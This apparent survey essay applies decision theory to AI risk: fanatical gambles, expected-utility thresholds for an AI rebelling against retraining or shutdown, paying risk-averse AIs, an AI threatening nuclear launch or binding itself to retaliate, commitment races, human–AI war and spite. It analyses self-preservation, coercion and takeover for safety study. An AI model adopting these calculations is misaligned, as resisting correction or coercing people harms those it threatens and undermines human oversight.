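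In the St Petersburg game, an old example, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays the player 2 units if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 1 unit to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. People usually offer only a small sum to play. An AI with linear utility would give up everything it had to play, although its chance of winning more than 1,000 units is about 1 in 500. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried versions of the game on 28 language models, and warn that cautious answers needn't come from the reasoning that makes people cautious.

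The game also seems to lead a linear agent into a kind of inconsistency, because the agent prefers the game to every prize it can pay. Any winnings are finite, so the agent would hand them back for another play, and then do the same again. A logarithmic agent values the original game at just 4 units, but prizes that grow faster would restore the problem. Only a ceiling on utility prevents the problem for prizes of every size.

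One reply to the worry about fanaticism is that a capable agent would have bounded utility, but capability alone doesn't seem to guarantee this. If almost any goal could go with almost any level of intelligence, as Bostrom argues, then a very intelligent AI could have a goal without a ceiling. It would also judge any proposal to add a ceiling by its existing goals, and would count the loss of the largest payoffs against it. Designers or training would probably have to set the ceiling from the start, and set it low enough to affect the AI's choices. The matter and energy within an AI's reach may be finite, which would limit even linear utility in practice, but that limit would be too high to stop the AI from betting a planet.

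A ceiling on utility also has odd results. Suppose someone offers the AI a sure prize, then a prize ten times as large with 99% of the previous chance of winning, and so on. An agent with no ceiling might accept every offer, and after a thousand of them its chance of winning would be about 0.004%. A bounded agent would eventually turn down ten times the prize to avoid a 1% drop in its chances. An AI that already had 99.5% of the most utility it could get would refuse that drop however large the prize.

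Another way out is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Mitchell Barrington objects that an agent following this rule would be indifferent between a tiny risk of killing one person and the same risk of killing a billion. In *Absolutist AI* (2023), he suggests forbidding certain acts outright, however much value they would produce. To let the AI take ordinary risks, such as driving to a shop, he multiplies the seriousness of a possible violation by its probability and rounds small results to zero. An AI under such a rule might refuse to start a nuclear war whatever the benefit. It would no longer be an expected utility maximiser, but it would still compare permitted acts by their expected value, so it could still gamble away its own future.

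### Mistakes about the odds

An agent that stakes everything on its estimate of the odds can destroy its own future if that estimate is wrong. In the earlier launch example, an AI that wrongly put its chance of surviving a war at 80% would launch, because it would value launching at 160 units and building its own power and chip supply at only 150.

A capable AI would have a strong incentive to check first. If it could test with certainty whether it would survive, it would launch only after a good result and build its own supply after a bad one. Given its beliefs, that plan is worth 0.80 × 200 + 0.20 × 150 = 190, so it would give up as much as 30 units to run the test. False beliefs are therefore most dangerous when the AI can't test them or has no time to. For example, it may be able to test a chip factory, but it could hardly run a trial of a nuclear war.

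Experience can also mislead an agent about risks that would kill it, because it only ever observes its own survival. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on its actual path approaches zero, whatever the true risk. For example, an AI might start out thinking it equally likely that its surroundings are perfectly safe or that they carry a 10% risk of death each year. If it survives for 50 years, it will put the chance that they are dangerous at about 0.5%, even if they are dangerous and it has been very lucky. It may still expect to die from acts it hasn't tried.

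Barrington argues that if designers deliberately gave an AI a false belief, such as that people are worth more than any beings that could replace them, it would lead the AI to other false beliefs. The AI would look for a reason why people were so valuable, might settle on their DNA, and might then replace them with creatures that had human DNA but no feelings. Each step would be reasonable given what the AI believed.

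### Last chances

An AI with accurate beliefs may still gamble if it has little to lose, like the one that launched because it expected people to switch it off within the hour. Suppose an AI expects 1 unit of utility from submitting to retraining or shutdown, 100 from a successful rebellion, and 0 from a failed one. Rebelling then has an expected utility of 100p, where p is the chance of success, so the AI will rebel whenever p is above 1%.

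The AI would need a better chance of success before it rebelled if it valued submission more or success less. If people could make submission worth 20 units, it would rebel only when its chance was above 20%. If the units instead measured resources, and the AI's utility from x units were 1 − e⁻ˣ, submission at its original one unit would give a utility of about 0.63 and success almost 1. The AI would then rebel only when its chance was above about 63%. But if submission gave it nothing, it would rebel at any chance above zero, however much it disliked risk.

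Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested both approaches. If people can't make AIs reliably safe, they might still build AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and commit themselves to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by successful aggression.

### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, develops this into a proposal for AI companies. Companies would train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that each extra dollar or chip is worth less to an AI than the last, and then pay the AIs for their work. This is meant as a second line of defence in case an AI turns out to have goals its developers never intended.

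Using payment alone to get an AI to cooperate would be prohibitively expensive. If an AI with linear utility thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it will cooperate only for more than half the universe, even if it is certain that people will pay. If it thinks the chance of payment is only 51%, it will want about 98% of the universe.

Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion, which means a utility function of the form

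u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. The ceiling is 1. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the AI values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. It would therefore take $40 for certain instead, but would still prefer the gamble to $5. The aversion is "constant" because the AI would make the same choices about these sums whether it had a dollar or a million. It therefore wouldn't become bolder as it grew richer.

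Let q be the AI's estimate of the chance that people will pay it for cooperating, and p its estimate of the chance that a rebellion would succeed. If failure and non-payment both leave it with nothing, and success brings vast wealth, then cooperating is better when

q × (1 − e^(−αx)) > p

where x is the payment. No payment is enough unless q is larger than p. If it is, the payment must be more than (1/α) × ln(q / (q − p)). Forethought works out the first case below, and the others follow from the same formula.

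| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of being paid | Smallest sufficient payment, in whole dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 95% | 99% | $321 |
| 99% | 98% | None |

The $394 is the present value of all future payments, equivalent to about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts them by 10% a year. Forethought would pay much more, partly as a margin for error and partly because future AIs might deserve fair pay. An AI with an α ten thousand times smaller would want about $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for superintelligent labour. If α is too large, however, the AI may prefer to steal a small sum. With α = 1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

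With a superintelligence, the hardest case is the table's last row. If the AI is almost certain to win, people can't easily make payment even more certain, and Forethought accepts that the AI would rebel. The proposal is aimed mainly at earlier, weaker AIs, which people could pay to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe.

Forethought argues that an AI that prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe would still be an expected utility maximiser, so nobody could exploit it with the usual series of losing trades. This is a reason to doubt that a clever AI would reason its way out of the preference, even though it may seem foolish. Some risk-averse agents refuse a single bet but would accept a thousand like it, because the average result becomes more predictable. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion would still refuse, because each independent bet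 multiplies the expected value of e^(−αw) by the same factor, so if one bet is a bad idea, a thousand are worse.

The function is bounded above but not below. Forethought imagines an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, with each blue paperclip counting like a dollar gained and each red one like a dollar lost. At α = 0.01, having 2,000 red paperclips gives a utility of about −485 million, whereas no number of blue ones can give more than 1. A one-in-100-million chance of the red paperclips therefore lowers the AI's expected utility by about 4.85, more than any number of blue ones could make up for. If such an AI cared about human welfare instead, it might drive humanity extinct to remove a small risk of some worse fate. So bounding utility only from above can prevent gambles for enormous gains while encouraging destruction to avoid small risks of very bad outcomes.

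Forethought thinks payment would often help here too, because the AI could spend the money on making a disaster less bad. In one example, an AI faces a 20% chance of a catastrophe that a successful rebellion would prevent. Rebelling has a 50% chance of success, so it would cut the chance of catastrophe to 10%. Cooperating would leave the chance at 20%, but the AI would have a 51% chance of being paid. The AI prefers to cooperate because its chance of facing the catastrophe without money would then be only 9.8%. Forethought still advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

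People may also have reason to want AIs to take risks. An AI that rebels at poor odds will probably fail and give people a warning, whereas a cautious one may wait until it is strong enough to win. Paying cautious AIs to reveal their goals could provide the warning without the danger, but only if they accept, and a patient AI that expected to become much stronger might refuse.

### Training risk aversion into language models

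The proposal depends on whether training on small bets affects an AI's behaviour when the stakes are enormous, since nobody can safely train it on real chances to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hypothetical choices. Before training, the language model Qwen3-8B chose the safe option, "Cooperate", in about 2% of cases with astronomical stakes. After training on low stakes with the best methods, it did so in about 70%. Zhang and colleagues do not consider this consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. A model that picks the risky option in even a few cases out of a hundred could pick it when it had a real chance to take over.

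In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a broader method on four models. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained each model to answer as it would if given the description. On two of the models, this carried over to new kinds of decision better than training on worked bets did. When the models could divide up a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu of options, those trained on worked bets often put all of it on the gamble. One of the character-trained models was instead too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference.

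These results are only weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the models chose between imaginary payoffs and Thornley worked on both experiments and the proposal. Ordinary training may have a similar effect. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk.

Dhoot and colleagues also found that the training had a side effect. In questionnaires afterwards, all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. If a more capable AI changed in the same way, it might refuse to risk its future on a coin toss but still give it up for a modest immediate gain.

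## The view that threats and punishments can be worth their cost

An AI can ruin itself without anyone else's involvement by betting its future on a coin toss. It has a further reason to take such risks when other agents react to what they expect it to do, because threatening an action that would hurt both sides may get it what it wants without having to carry out the threat. Some threats fail, however, so a perfectly consistent maximiser could end up destroying things it values.

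In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a declaration that, if the other side does not comply, you will do something you would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is usually a threat, whereas telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, because you would want to call them anyway.

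A threat in Schelling's sense also differs from spite, because the person making it hopes never to carry it out. Schelling points out in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that coercion works only if the two sides' interests are not completely opposed. If each side most enjoyed the other's pain, they would simply hurt each other, and neither would have anything to offer in return for compliance.

### When a threat pays

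Suppose that an agent gains D if its target complies and loses C if the target refuses and the agent carries out the threat. Without a threat, it gets nothing. If p is the chance of compliance, the threat pays when

pD − (1 − p)C > 0, or p > C / (C + D)

With D = 10 and C = 100, the chance of compliance must be above 91%.

In the earlier launch example, depending on people was worth 100 units to the AI, building its own power and chip supply 150, and launching 5. Suppose people are stopping it from building that supply, and the AI threatens to launch unless they let it. It gains 50 units if they comply and loses 95 if they refuse and it launches, so the threat is worth making if people are more than 66% likely to comply. If the AI instead expected people to switch it off within the hour, it would rather launch than submit, so saying that it would launch would be only a warning.

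Unlike a promise, a threat requires its maker to give something up when it fails rather than when it succeeds. Schelling concludes that a threat certain to work can't be too large, unless its size makes it hard to believe. Real threats can fail, for example because the message doesn't arrive, the target has already committed itself, or the threatener has misjudged what the target wants.

This gives the threatener a reason to threaten a risk of disaster rather than certain disaster. Let π be the probability that it carries out the threat after a refusal. If the target loses L by complying and H by being punished, it should comply when πH is more than L. With L = 10 and H = 200, any π above 5% is enough. At π = 10%, the threatener loses only 10 units on average after a refusal, so the threat is worthwhile if the chance of compliance is above 50%, compared with 91% when punishment is certain.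 This calculation assumes that a smaller threat is no more likely to fail, which Schelling calls a somewhat special assumption. Where it holds, an AI might do better by raising the risk of nuclear war than by threatening to start one with certainty.

Some threats can also be carried out by accident. In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun and the driver speeds up, threatening to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker won't believe the driver until the car is going dangerously fast, and by then it may crash before he can comply. If the threatener gains D = 10 from compliance and loses C = 100 in an accident, threatening even a target who is sure to comply is worthwhile only if the chance of an accident is below 9%.

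### After the target refuses

Once the target has refused, the threatener can no longer gain D. It can back down and get 0, or carry out the threat and get −100, so a maximiser backs down. The target can work this out in advance, so it refuses, and the maximiser has no reason to make the threat. Schelling writes that if I threaten to blow us both up unless you close the window, you know that I won't do it unless I have somehow left myself no choice.

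Even a sincere threat may not be carried out if the other side refuses to comply. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling says that nations have meant their threats and then changed their minds when the time came to act. Readers of *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a forum post on his earlier book, argued over such a case. One asked why the United States didn't announce after the Second World War that it would use nuclear weapons against any country that tried to build its own. Another asked what the president should do if he learned two years later that Britain had an advanced programme, and whether he would bomb London. The first proposed publishing a list of sites and bombing one a day until Britain gave in, and expected this threat to deter Britain from starting a programme. The others doubted that any government could go through with it.

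Dividing a threat into steps has some logic. Schelling suggests cutting foreign aid a little for each small misuse of funds, because the recipient will find a small cut more believable than a complete break. Carrying out the early steps also shows that the later ones will follow. But the threatener still needs some reason to take the early steps, and using a nuclear bomb is a very large early step.

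### Binding oneself

One way to make a threat credible is to give up the option of backing down. A driver who is going too fast to stop forces the other driver to yield. A government can hand the decision to an agent who would lose money or standing by being lenient. Schelling also mentions giving the authority to punish to sadists, who will want to use it.

An agent can also attach a penalty to backing down from a threat. With C = 100, the penalty has to be more than 100. If it is only 80, the agent will still back down after a refusal and lose 80 units that it could have kept by not making the threat.

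An AI might bind itself more easily than a person can, for example by starting a program that launches missiles under certain conditions and that it can't stop. If it put the chance of compliance at 95%, binding itself would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units. In the other 5% of cases, the missiles would launch even though the AI would by then prefer that they didn't. None of this is self-defeating by the definition used here, because the AI chose the best available option when it started the program and had no choice to make afterwards.

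Both sides would then want to undo the commitment, but they would disagree about how, and Schelling thinks they might fail to cooperate in undoing it. From the start, the AI also has a reason to make the commitment hard to undo, because a target that sees a loophole will expect the AI to use it. A convincing threat therefore leaves little room for judgement, so the AI is more likely to carry it out after a false alarm or a misunderstanding.

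### Reputation

Carrying out a failed threat can also be worthwhile if it makes later targets comply. If the agent loses 100 units by carrying out the threat and gains 10 each time a later target complies as a result, more than ten targets must comply for it to come out ahead.

Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century history of India on the Bhats and Charans, hereditary bards who guarded treasure and guaranteed agreements. If robbers approached, a bard would threaten to wound himself and, if that failed, to kill himself or his child. Few people wanted to be responsible for a bard's death. The historian reports that the bards never hesitated to die to preserve the power that made their caste important. A bard who died gained nothing further, but the others could go on carrying gold through country where a strong armed escort would not have kept it safe.

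This reasoning has a difficulty if everyone knows when the encounters will end. The economist Reinhard Selten described it in 1978 as the chain-store paradox. In his example, a chain has shops in 20 towns, and a local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop.

| What happens in a town | Chain gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The rival enters and the chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
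| The rival enters and the chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

The chain would like to frighten rivals away with a price war in the first town or two. But in the last town it has nobody left to frighten, so it will share the market. The rival in town 19 therefore knows that a price war there couldn't influence town 20, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. The chain never fights and earns 40, although it would earn 95 if it fought once and scared off the other 19 rivals. Selten found no mistake in the logic, but admitted that in the chain's position he would fight.

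In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little uncertainty can restore the chain's reputation. Suppose the rivals think there is a 1% chance that the chain is the type that always fights, perhaps because its owner enjoys it. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is ordinary. A rival stays out if it thinks a price war is more than 50% likely. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, when n towns remain, including the rival's own, the rival stays out if the chance that the chain is the type that always fights is above (½)ⁿ. This threshold is about 0.8% for n = 7 and 1.6% for n = 6. With a 1% chance, the first 14 rivals stay out, and an ordinary chain has to consider fighting only in the last six towns.

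An AI that doesn't want revenge could gain in the same way if others had a small suspicion that it did. It would have to punish early defiance to maintain that suspicion, so most of the time its behaviour would look the same as a vengeful agent's.

Reputation is a much weaker reason for an act that ends the series of encounters. If a nuclear war would leave the AI without power or anyone to impress, launching is like fighting in the last town. The reputation argument mostly supports smaller punishments, unless the AI expects to deal with other powerful agents who will learn what it did.

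### Whether to carry out a deterrent threat that has failed

Some agents might retaliate because they had adopted a disposition to do so. During the Cold War, philosophers argued about whether this could be rational. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka considered a nation that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill huge numbers of innocent people and achieve nothing. He argued that it could be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. He also thought that a fully rational and good leader might be unable to form it, because they would know they would have no reason to retaliate. Such a leader might first have to become less rational or less good.

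Kavka later simplified the problem with his toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You get the money in the morning, whether or not you drink. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. You know this at midnight, so Kavka doubted that you could intend to drink.

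David Gauthier disagreed in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He argued that an agent should judge the policy of threatening as a whole, including the chance of having to carry out the threat. In the example with a 95% chance of compliance, the policy is worth 4.5 units, so it is rational to adopt it. Gauthier held that retaliating if the threat fails must then be rational too, because it is part of the policy. Kavka judged the intention and the act separately, so on his view a good reason to form the intention does not give the agent a reason to retaliate later at a loss of 100.

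Gauthier changed his mind about such cases in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he asked whether carrying out a plan would leave the agent better off than never having adopted it. Someone who gains 10 from another person's help and loses 5 by returning it as promised is still 5 ahead, so keeping the promise passes this test. An agent whose one-off threat has failed would get −100 by carrying it out, but would have had 0 if it had never made the threat, so retaliating fails the test.

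The philosophers disagreed about whether rationality should be assessed for single acts or for whole policies, and causal and logical decision theory differ on the same question. An agent that maximises expected utility act by act, as in the model used here, fits Kavka's view, because retaliating after a refusal would be self-defeating for it. But on that view, such an agent might still deliberately change itself beforehand so that it would retaliate, and software may be much better at this than a national leader.

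### Rewriting the utility function

In 2008 Omohundro suggested that an AI might add a term to its utility function that encouraged revenge even when revenge left the AI worse off, and then show the change to an opponent to deter an attack. Suppose the AI subtracts 101 units from any outcome in which it does not punish a refusal. After a refusal, backing down is worth −101 and carrying out the threat is worth −100, so it carries out the threat. The change is worth 4.5 units by the AI's old utility function, the same as any other way of binding itself. After the change, an AI that began with no interest in hurting anyone would want revenge for its own sake.

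This can be consistent with the argument that an AI will protect its goals, even though the two seem to conflict. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that another agent can make giving up a goal the best way to serve it.

Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and can read its source code. The stronger AI orders the captive to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the captive refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the captive obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying produces more paperclips, so the captive rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this does not seem to work on an AI that follows functional decision theory. He and two colleagues collected many similar cases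 in 2020. He expects final goals to change rarely, if ever, outside such strategic situations.

The pressure doesn't always push an AI towards revenge. A weak AI that feared being switched off might give real weight to people's welfare, because they wouldn't trust it otherwise. It might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail.

An AI that rewrites its own goals to make its threats or promises credible benefits only if other agents can observe the change and their beliefs matter to it. An AI that quickly became much stronger than everyone else would have little need to reassure or frighten them. A weaker one would prefer to fake the change and get the benefits without being bound, so others would look for evidence that was hard to forge and worry that it might have hidden a way to switch back. The ability to rewrite goals could also weaken ordinary reputation. An AI that had broken its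 word could offer to install a stronger dislike of lying, so it would have less to lose by breaking its word.

### Commitment races

If committing to an action brings an advantage, every agent would like to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
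| **A drives on** | 10, 0 | −100, −100 |

If A is certain to drive on, B does best by swerving, and the reverse is also true. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the game theorist Roger Myerson uses a game with the same structure to explain property. Two people can each claim something valuable or leave it to the other, and they avoid a fight if they agree on who owns it.

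Without such an idea, they may choose at random. Myerson shows that neither side can gain by changing its strategy if each claims with probability V / (V + c), where V is the value of winning and c is the cost of a fight. With these payoffs, each driver drives on about 9% of the time, and they crash in about 0.8% of games. On average they gain nothing, because the losses from the rare crashes offset the gains from winning.

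In a game of chicken, a driver can do better by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window first, because the other driver then has to swerve. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that superintelligent AIs could face the same incentive to commit first. He is concerned with agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not about how a situation arose. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and "cowards" because they will give in to a credible threat, even an unfair one, unless doing so would invite too many more.

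Both drivers may throw out their steering wheels before either sees the other do it. If A thinks there is a 5% chance that B has already done so, committing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units, so A commits. A would hold back only if it put that chance above about 9%. B may reason the same way from the same estimate, in which case they crash.

In Kokotajlo's post, whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it knows about the others when it commits, so the first need not be the earliest in time. An AI that studies its rivals thoroughly may discover that one of them has already made a demand, and then its best response is to submit. It therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little, which is also when it is most likely to choose badly.

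His example involves two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but define it using different mathematical rules for fair division. One treats any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

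Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units of energy. A's utility is proportional to its energy, and B's to the square root of its energy. The Nash rule gives A 66.7 units and B 33.3, while the other rule gives A 61.8 and B 38.2. If A has committed itself to the Nash rule and B to the other, each only to protect itself from bullies, their demands add up to 104.9 units. That is 4.9 more than there are, so they go to war.

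To the objection that a superintelligence would foresee this, Kokotajlo replies that the AIs would weigh the value of further thought against the value of committing early, and could still commit much sooner than would be best for both. Brutal threats are rare in human society, but he argues that an AI could alter its own code to make a commitment that no person could keep, and that some AIs might be too strong for others to punish. He hopes that an AI so easily rushed would fall for many other bad arguments and be too foolish to be dangerous, but he wouldn't rely on it.

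He is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem, and describes his claims as weakly held. Schelling had already noticed that the fear of both sides committing at once discourages each from doing so. In the example above, A won't commit once its estimate of that risk passes 9%. How often AIs would crash therefore depends on how well they could estimate what others had done, and on whether they could see one another's commitments in time.

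### War between rational parties

Wars destroy things that both sides could have divided, so rational enemies should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why they sometimes don't. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's answer to conflict between people and AIs.

Suppose A and B are dividing resources worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the resources. A expects p(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). If p is 50% and d is 20%, each expects 0.4, so both prefer peace under any division that gives A between 40% and 60%.

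This range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If d is 20% and each side puts its own chance of victory at 70%, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division can give both that much. At this value of d, they can't agree on a settlement if their estimates add up to more than 125%.

Two rational sides could hold such different estimates if each had private information. They can't simply tell each other what they know, because a weak side gains by claiming to be strong. Offering proof can also be risky. Schelling notes that showing an enemy that a new weapon works may help it prepare a defence. Goldstein expects these problems to be unusually severe between people and AIs, because test scores are a poor guide to an AI's chances in a war, neither side would have earlier wars to learn from, and the two might interpret the same evidence differently.

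Even with perfect information, war can start because one side is becoming stronger. Suppose people and an AI divide resources worth 1 in each of six periods. People have a 60% chance of winning a war now, but this will fall to 20% after the first period. War destroys a fifth of everything and gives the winner the rest, so fighting now gives people an expected 0.6 × 0.8 × 6 = 2.88. If they wait, the AI can offer them as little as 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in each later period, since a war would get them no more by then. Even if it gave them everything in the first period, they would end up with only 1 + 5 × 0.16 = 1.8, so they attack.

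The AI would have been willing to promise people half of everything. That is worth 3 units to each side, more than either expects from war. But people can't trust it to keep the promise once it is strong. The war happens because the AI can't commit to the deal, unlike the crash in Chicken, which happens because players can commit too easily.

An AI might strike first if it expected people to attack, or if it expected to become weaker, for instance because its developers were about to replace it. Goldstein notes that some compromises would themselves change the balance of power. For example, if people and an AI settle a dispute by installing an off switch, the AI is weaker in every later dispute. He also cites Fearon's result that bargaining can often prevent war if power shifts gradually. Sudden jumps in AI ability would therefore be especially dangerous.

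Even after a war has started, the two sides may want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have relied on obvious limits, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These work partly because both sides have cities and civilians to lose. An AI might have neither, and might run in data centres inside human cities, so it is less clear what either side could offer to spare.

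Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human levels of power. He compares a far stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who would lose too little by fighting to make a bargain worthwhile. The model therefore applies more naturally to an AI that is not yet far more powerful than people, or to several superintelligences facing one another, than to a single superintelligence dealing with humanity.

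## The view that an AI could want others' harm for its own sake

A spiteful AI would give up less than a non-spiteful one by carrying out a failed threat, because it wants the target to lose. It might also harm people who had nothing to offer it and posed no danger to it.

An AI that wants others' harm for its own sake can still be a perfect utility maximiser, because the model does not limit what an agent can value. The AI in the launch example that wanted a war for its own sake fits the model in this way.

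A spiteful AI would still usually have a reason to survive. If it wants to keep frustrating people for years, it would lose most of what it wants in a war that destroyed it or left nobody to frustrate. It would do better to build its own supply of power and chips first. An AI is more likely to launch a suicidal attack if a single act would satisfy it, for example if it wants to avenge a particular wrong and expects no later chance.

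### Spite, vengefulness and sadism

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. Their examples are generalised spite (towards others in general), vengefulness (towards those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm) and spite towards a particular group. They wrote the paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AIs.

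Suppose an AI runs a port. If it has generalised spite, it delays every ship it can. If it is vengeful, it delays only the ships of a company that once tried to switch it off. If it has spite towards a group, it delays only the ships of one country. In each case, it would do this even if the delays achieved nothing else. An AI that delayed the company's ships to discourage other companies from switching it off would not count as vengeful, because it would be using punishment as a means to an end.

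An AI that wants others' harm only under some conditions may pass any test that doesn't create those conditions. A vengeful AI, for example, might treat everyone well for years because nobody had wronged it.

Sadism, a final preference for others to suffer, only partly overlaps with spite. A spiteful AI might secretly ignore a dead man's will, which would frustrate what he wanted without causing any pain. A sadistic AI would have no interest in doing that, but it would want people to be in pain even if they didn't mind the pain.

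### Bargaining with a spiteful agent

A simple way to represent spite is to subtract part of the other side's gain from the agent's own. Suppose two agents divide 100 units, and an agent that receives x has the utility

u = x − a(100 − x)

where a measures its spite. At a = 0 it cares only about its own share. At a = 0.5 it would give up one unit to cost the other agent anything more than two.

If they fight, half of the units are destroyed and each has an even chance of taking the remaining 50. Each therefore expects 25 units for itself and 25 for the other, which is worth 25 − 25a. An agent accepts a share x if

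x − a(100 − x) ≥ 25 − 25a, or x ≥ (25 + 75a) / (1 + a)

The table shows what happens when both agents have the same a.

| Spite (a) | Smallest share each accepts | Shares for one agent that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 to 75 |
| 0.5 | 41.7 | 41.7 to 58.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 only |
| 2 | 58.3 | None |

When a = 1, an agent cares only about the difference between the two shares. Fighting reduces both shares by the same amount on average, so the agent no longer minds the destruction. When a is above 1, both agents would rather fight than accept an equal split.

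Spite also makes mistakes more dangerous. Suppose two agents each wrongly put their own chance of victory at 70%. Without spite, each expects 35 units from fighting, so they can still agree on an equal split. With spite at a = 0.5, each would insist on at least 51.7 units, so no split satisfies both and they fight. Macé and colleagues add that spite could stop well-meaning AIs from forming alliances to deter dangerous ones.

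A spiteful agent can usually still make a deal with one that has no spite. In this example, two agents with different levels of spite can agree as long as the product of their values of a is at most 1. If one agent has a = 0.5 and the other has a = 0, the spiteful agent will accept anything from 41.7 units, and the other will let it have up to 75. The midpoint is 58.3, compared with 50 if neither had any spite. The spiteful agent gets more because the other knows that it minds fighting less.

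### When others can see the spite

This advantage is one of four reasons Macé and colleagues give why training might produce spite. An AI could also become spiteful because harming rivals raised its score, because it imitated people, or because something it learned in training generalised badly.

Economists have studied how evolution could favour spite through its effect on how others behave. In an example that fits their models, two firms make the same product at no cost. The price is 120 minus their combined output, and each firm knows the other's goal. An ordinary firm maximises its own profit. A spiteful firm maximises its own profit minus a third of its rival's profit, so it makes more to push the price down. An ordinary rival then does best by making less.

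| | Own profit if the rival is ordinary | Own profit if the rival is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary firm** | 1,600 | 1,296 |
| **Spiteful firm** | 1,728 | 1,350 |

A firm makes more money if it is spiteful, whatever its rival is like. If the more profitable type spreads, both firms end up spiteful and earn 1,350 each, less than the 1,600 each they would have earned without spite.

Let b be the amount by which each unit one firm makes lowers the other's price. In the example, b is 1. The economist Alex Possajennikov found in 2000 that the level of spite that evolution can't displace in such games is a = b / (2 + b), which gives the one third used here. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved the stronger result that, when b is below 0.4, a population that starts with every level of spite and altruism in the model's range will converge on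 this level. At b = 0.2, the level is about 0.09. If the agents' actions help each other instead, b is negative and the population becomes moderately altruistic.

A player who departs slightly from maximising their own payoff loses very little directly, because the payoff hardly changes near its peak. The departure can have a much larger effect on what other players do. *What to maximize if you must* (2007), a companion paper by the same economists, shows that some degree of distortion benefits the player in almost every game and for almost every kind of distortion. The helpful distortion might be altruism or overconfidence, so this is not a general argument for spite.

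The advantage also depends on others being able to see an agent's preferences. If they never can, distorted preferences only lower the agent's payoff, and Heifetz and colleagues report that the distortion dies out. The advantage disappears too if the rival ignores what it sees. Against a firm that always makes 40 units, the ordinary amount, the spiteful firm would earn about 1,556, less than the 1,600 it would earn without spite.

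DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, studied what happens when agents can ignore each other in this way. In a single game, if there is any penalty for working out a response, evolution favours agents that always take the same ordinary action, and spite disappears. But across several games, such an agent needs a separate rule for each. If the penalty for those extra rules is large enough, an agent with one spiteful or altruistic utility function for every game can do better. A general-purpose AI, which has to deal with many kinds of situation, seems closer to the second case.

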